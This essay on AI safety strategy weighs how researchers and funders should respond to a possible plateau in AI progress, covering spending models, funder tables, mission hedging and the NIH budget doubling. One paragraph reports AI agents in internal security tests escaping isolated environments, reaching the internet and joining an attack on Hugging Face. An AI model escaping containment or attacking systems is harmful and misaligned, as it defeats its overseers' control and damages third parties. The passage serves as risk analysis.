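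Urgency also takes people away from work on present harms, such as unfair automated decisions and leaks of private data, and from slow projects like Ord's book. If these drawbacks together made wrongly staying urgent three times as bad as first assumed, a ratio of nine would fall to three and the threshold would fall from 90% to 75%. That is a substantial change, but still far from enough to justify relaxing early in a slowdown.

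### Risks that would remain in a plateau

A plateau would postpone the dangers of much more capable AI, but today's models can already do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal security tests had escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

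If the price of computing power kept falling by 30% a year, a fixed budget would run about six times as many copies of a model after five years. The rate of harmful incidents per copy would then have to fall by five sixths to keep the total constant. Over the same period, the cost of training an equally capable model would fall from $1 billion to about $170 million, so more organisations could build one without the leading developers' safeguards.

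People would keep finding better uses for existing models. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe two research systems built around the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. Experts rejected both papers that one system wrote, while reviewers judged the other's papers to be as good as accepted conference papers. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the second system's tasks were easier to score, but it suggests that a lot can depend on the software around a model. The Northlines reports that in the OECD's scenario for stalled progress, people also keep spreading and applying existing AI.

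Wider use would make any later recovery in AI progress more dangerous. Leicht notes that the early flaws of language models did little harm because few people depended on them. After a plateau, businesses and governments would already have AI built into their work, so they could adopt a new generation and its flaws almost at once.

### Choices for December 2026

The December scorecard gives about a 3% chance that a plateau begins in 2027. At that probability, relaxing makes sense only if relaxing when no plateau comes would do less than a thirtieth as much harm as staying urgent when one does. Alignment researchers should therefore plan mainly for fast progress. Those who can already contribute should mostly work on current models, their immediate successors and the tests both must pass.

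Long-term work should still get somewhere between an eighth and a quarter of the field's effort, as a reasonable starting point. Multiplier's weights put 13% of the adjusted importance after 2036, and the gentler weights put 28% there. Students and theorists are well suited to this work because they have the least urgent work to give up.

Some choices make sense under all four diagnoses:

- Build evaluations that test behaviour and can run on any kind of system.
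- Record which features of today's models each safety result depends on, and repeat the important experiments when a new design appears.
- Write up unfinished theory clearly enough for another researcher, or an AI, to continue it.
- Keep monitoring models after release, because people will go on using them even if better ones stop arriving.
- Give regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow the technology. Leicht favours this over narrow rules because it depends less on any one forecast.

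A five-year doctorate doesn't belong on this list because it is a bet on slow progress. Neither does a patch for a single model, which helps only while that model or a closely related one is in use.

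## When to spend safety money and how much to hold back

Funders have to decide how much money to keep for later because they cannot get back what they have already spent, whereas a laboratory can move a researcher to another project within weeks. Some of funders' wealth is in AI companies, so a slowdown could shrink their savings just as they are deciding how to use them.

### Where the money comes from

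Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, which gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because some funders give through others on the list.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook |
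| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Donors it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | Over a dozen donors, none of them AI companies or their staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz |
| Eight others | $62 million | $238 million | Various |

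More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

No funder publishes enough about its investments to show how much of this money depends on AI shares. The OpenAI Foundation, with 13% of the expected total, depends on them almost entirely. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. Benjamin Todd wrote in *AI stocks could crash* that, as far as he could tell, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation still held shares in Meta, which develops its own models. The three funders that rely on AI shares account for about 70% of the 2026 total. A crash would remove less than that because the donors also own other assets.

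Anthropic's stock-market listing in November could make the field much more dependent on AI shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that the company's charitable commitments are worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. Roughly half belongs to a new Public Benefit Fund, and the rest is shares pledged by employees and the company's matching gifts. The total changes by about $16 billion for every $10 change in the share price.

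Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price of $83. Less than a month before the listing, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put the value about 30% lower, using the last private share price. The pledges are also revocable, according to Anthropic's filing.

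Little of this money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, because global health and animal welfare charities also hope for some of it. But if 1% of the $156 billion went to AI safety each year, that would nearly match what all 13 funders expect to give in 2026.

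### Whether to spend now or save

Compared with a dollar spent today, a dollar saved for a year is worth

(1 + investment return) × (1 − chance that the decisive period comes first) × (usefulness of a dollar next year ÷ usefulness today)

The decisive period is when people make the most important choices about powerful AI. Suppose savings earn 7% a year and a dollar will be as useful next year as it is now, but worth nothing if the decisive period arrives before it is spent. If the chance of that period arriving within the year is 8%, a saved dollar is worth 98 cents on average, so waiting costs almost nothing. If the chance is 50%, it is worth 54 cents.

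The usefulness of safety spending can change faster than invested money grows. But funders pick the best projects first, so doubling a year's spending doesn't double the results. One guess, explained in the next section, is that doubling adds only 23% to that year's research. Spending $2 billion in one year and nothing in the next would then achieve about 40% less than spending $1 billion in each.

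The same guess gives a reason to spend before the Anthropic money arrives. If the field's spending triples, an extra dollar achieves less than half as much as before. But if Anthropic's shares collapse and the donations never come, a dollar saved elsewhere becomes unusually valuable.

Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. It also says its own staff time is the main limit on its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, estimates that each new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year. That estimate may be high, since the post is meant to attract applicants, but both sources suggest that a funder can't safely assume it could spend its savings quickly in an emergency.

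### A model of the best spending rate

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, combined these considerations in a model. It imagines a single funder who wants to raise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, turns out well. Each year the funder divides its money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. With their main inputs, the model is roughly

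- change in money = investment growth − spending
- change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research
- change in influence = (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × competition factor − 25% of existing influence
- chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (preparedness − midpoint)))

Preparedness combines research and influence. The competition factor shrinks as more groups try to influence developers. The last formula is an S-curve, so extra preparation helps most in the middle and little at either end. A computer then searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest average chance of success, given the probability that AGI arrives in each year and a 2% annual discount for other catastrophes.

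The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's capital. Some cells are ranges because Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
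| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

When safety is hard and AGI is far away, the funder saves, because small efforts now would fall on the flat lower end of the S-curve. When AGI is near, saving has little point. Funders were actually spending at most 3% a year, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that they should probably spend more.

The exact rates are not very reliable. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The model also leaves out safety research that other people pay for. When Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best simple plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

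The assumption of smooth growth failed less than three weeks after Cook and Corlouer published, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. They had estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement, which then supplied much of the field's money, had $32.3 billion. More than half of that was Bankman-Fried's fortune.

The model is still useful for judging how much a plateau should matter. In the medium case, moving the median arrival date from 2030 to 2040 cuts the best spending rate from 30% to 12%, which is a large reduction but far from a reason to stop spending. A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. Changing one's confidence in either by less than 10 percentage points made almost no difference to the results, so funders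 can ignore most monthly news about AI progress.

We can't say whether the field now spends too much or too little, because nobody knows how much capital it has. Expected giving of $1.85 billion is 30% of the field's capital if it has about $6 billion, or 12% if it has about $15 billion. A tenth of Anthropic's charitable commitments would be enough to raise that capital from $6 billion to more than $15 billion.

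### The case for holding AI shares

Charities often refuse to own shares in companies whose work they oppose. The economist Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, showed that some should do the opposite. A charity that fights lung cancer needs more money when more people smoke, which is also when tobacco companies earn more. Roth Tran calls buying their shares for this reason mission hedging. In the model, the benefit of moving money into such a share is

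covariance of its extra return with the value of money to the charity + average value of money × average extra return

Covariance measures how much two things rise and fall together. The first term can therefore justify owning a share that earns no more than others on average.

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar spent on AI safety does three times as much good if progress is fast. AI shares double in the fast case and halve in the slow one, while a diversified fund grows by 25% in both, so the two investments have the same average return. Each dollar invested in AI shares then does (2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ 2 = 3.25 units of good on average, compared with 2.5 for the diversified fund, an advantage of 30%.

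In practice, share prices follow an industry's progress only loosely. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* compared revenue with share returns across 66 industries from 1973 to 2013 and found an average correlation of 0.21, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Subtracting the whole market's movement lowered the correlation to 0.04. In the example above, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that AI shares double in 60% of fast cases and 40% of slow ones. Their advantage would then fall from 30% to 6%, and a slightly better average return elsewhere would cancel it.

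Past correlations may understate the benefit in the most extreme case. Todd suggests that if AI began to transform the economy, AI companies could grow from about 5% of the stock market to more than half, and their shares would beat the market about tenfold. *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* describes AI safety as one of the two most promising uses of the strategy, partly because many donors are sure enough of the cause to commit money to it. However, if fast progress leads an AI company to withhold a dangerous model, the company loses sales, so its shares could fall just when safety money is most needed.

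Owning AI shares also gives funders a reason to oppose a pause in AI development, as a reader of Todd's post objected. Coefficient Giving avoids part of this problem by normally donating its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity, according to Manifund.

The case for mission hedging is weakest for funders who don't already own AI shares. The field as a whole is already heavily hedged through Anthropic, its staff and the OpenAI Foundation, but it lacks money that would still be there after a crash.

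### When a crash comes at the wrong time

If a $100 million safety fund holds $70 million in AI shares and $30 million in cash, a 60% fall in the shares would reduce them to $28 million and the fund to $58 million. At $25 million a year, the fund could then pay for little more than two years of grants instead of four.

A fall of that size is quite possible. Shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell about 60% in 2022, and when Todd wrote, option prices implied roughly a 15% chance that they would lose more than half their value within a year. At that rate, the chance of such a loss in at least one of three years is almost 40%. Other shares would probably fall at the same time, and safety advocates might lose credibility as well as money.

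A crash in AI shares does little harm to a safety fund that holds them as a mission hedge if AI progress slows too, because the fund then needs less money. But share prices can fall while progress continues. Technology shares fell in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and clean energy and self-driving cars also kept improving after investors had lost confidence in them. A safety fund that cut its grants whenever share prices fell could lose experienced researchers just before it needed them.

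### After the health-research budget doubled

The best-documented funding swing in research is the doubling of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget, from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. The doubling surprised researchers, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*. Universities had grown used to rising budgets, and *The writing on the wall* describes how they hired more scientists, built more laboratories and made salaries more dependent on grants.

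Then growth stopped, and by 2015 the NIH budget had lost 22% of its purchasing power, as *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* reports. The number of applicants for its main research grants rose from about 60,000 in the five years ending in 2003 to nearly 90,000 in the five years ending in 2015. About 27,500 applicants received a grant in each period, so the success rate fell from 46% to 31%.

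Young researchers suffered most. The boom had created many temporary posts, but according to *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, the number of permanent ones didn't rise to match. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* found that grants moved towards senior scientists and safer projects. Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, calls the boom's effects mixed and recommends that any future funding increase include money for evaluation.

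AI safety funding is growing much faster, more than tripling in one year on Manifund's figures. The field could therefore face a worse version of the same problem if funding stopped growing after organisations had hired for further growth. But private funders can save during a boom, whereas the NIH generally had to spend each year's budget within the year.

### A rule for spending and saving

The rule below is for a hypothetical $100 million fund that expects no new donations. The rule's numbers are judgments, informed by the model and the NIH's experience.

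The fund tracks the probability of a lasting plateau and the price of AI shares. The probability determines the spending target, and the last column gives the limit on how quickly grants can fall.

| Probability of a lasting plateau | Yearly target | Limit on cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 25% of the fund | No cut while the reserve lasts |
| 25–75% | 20% of the fund | At most 20% a year while the reserve lasts |
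| Above 75% | 12% of the fund | Reach the target over three years |

The fund keeps a reserve of cash and short-term government bonds large enough to cover two years of grants. A slowdown deep enough to count as a plateau can take about eight months to show up in time horizons, and grantees then need perhaps a year to find other donors or shrink in an orderly way. At most 20% of the fund goes into AI shares, and the rest of the money outside the reserve goes into a broad mix of other shares. The fund does not sell shares to refill the reserve while AI shares are more than 40% below their highest price of the past year.

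**Review dates.** The fund reviews the probability in March, June, September and December and sets its budget each December. It moves to a different row of the table only if two consecutive reviews agree. It also holds an extra review within two weeks after a 40% fall in AI shares and after each of the dates by which Anthropic's employees and founders can sell their shares, in mid-May and mid-November 2027.

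In December 2026, the chance that a plateau begins within a year is about 3%. The fund should therefore plan to spend $25 million in 2027. It should hold $50 million in reserve, $20 million in AI shares and $30 million in other shares. If it can't find $25 million of good projects, it should spend less.

Suppose AI progress stalls throughout 2027, AI shares lose 60% and other shares lose 20%. After paying its grants, the fund has $57 million left, with $25 million in reserve, $24 million in other shares and $8 million in AI shares. If progress has also fallen further than research inputs can explain, and several independent measures agree, the probability of a lasting plateau is about 40%. The target for grants would then be $11.4 million, but the limit on cuts keeps them at $20 million, which the reserve can cover. If the stall has neither sign, the probability stays near 10% and grants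 stay at $25 million.

The earlier fund, with 70% in AI shares, would have $33 million left after paying the same grants in 2027. To pay $20 million in 2028, it would have to sell more than half of its AI shares at the bottom of the market.

The reserve is costly if AI booms instead. If AI shares tripled in 2027 and other shares stayed flat, the cautious fund would end the year with $115 million and the other with $215 million. The extra $100 million would help only if the second fund could find good projects for it before the decisive period ended. Anthropic's donors would also be much richer and would be competing to fund the same projects.
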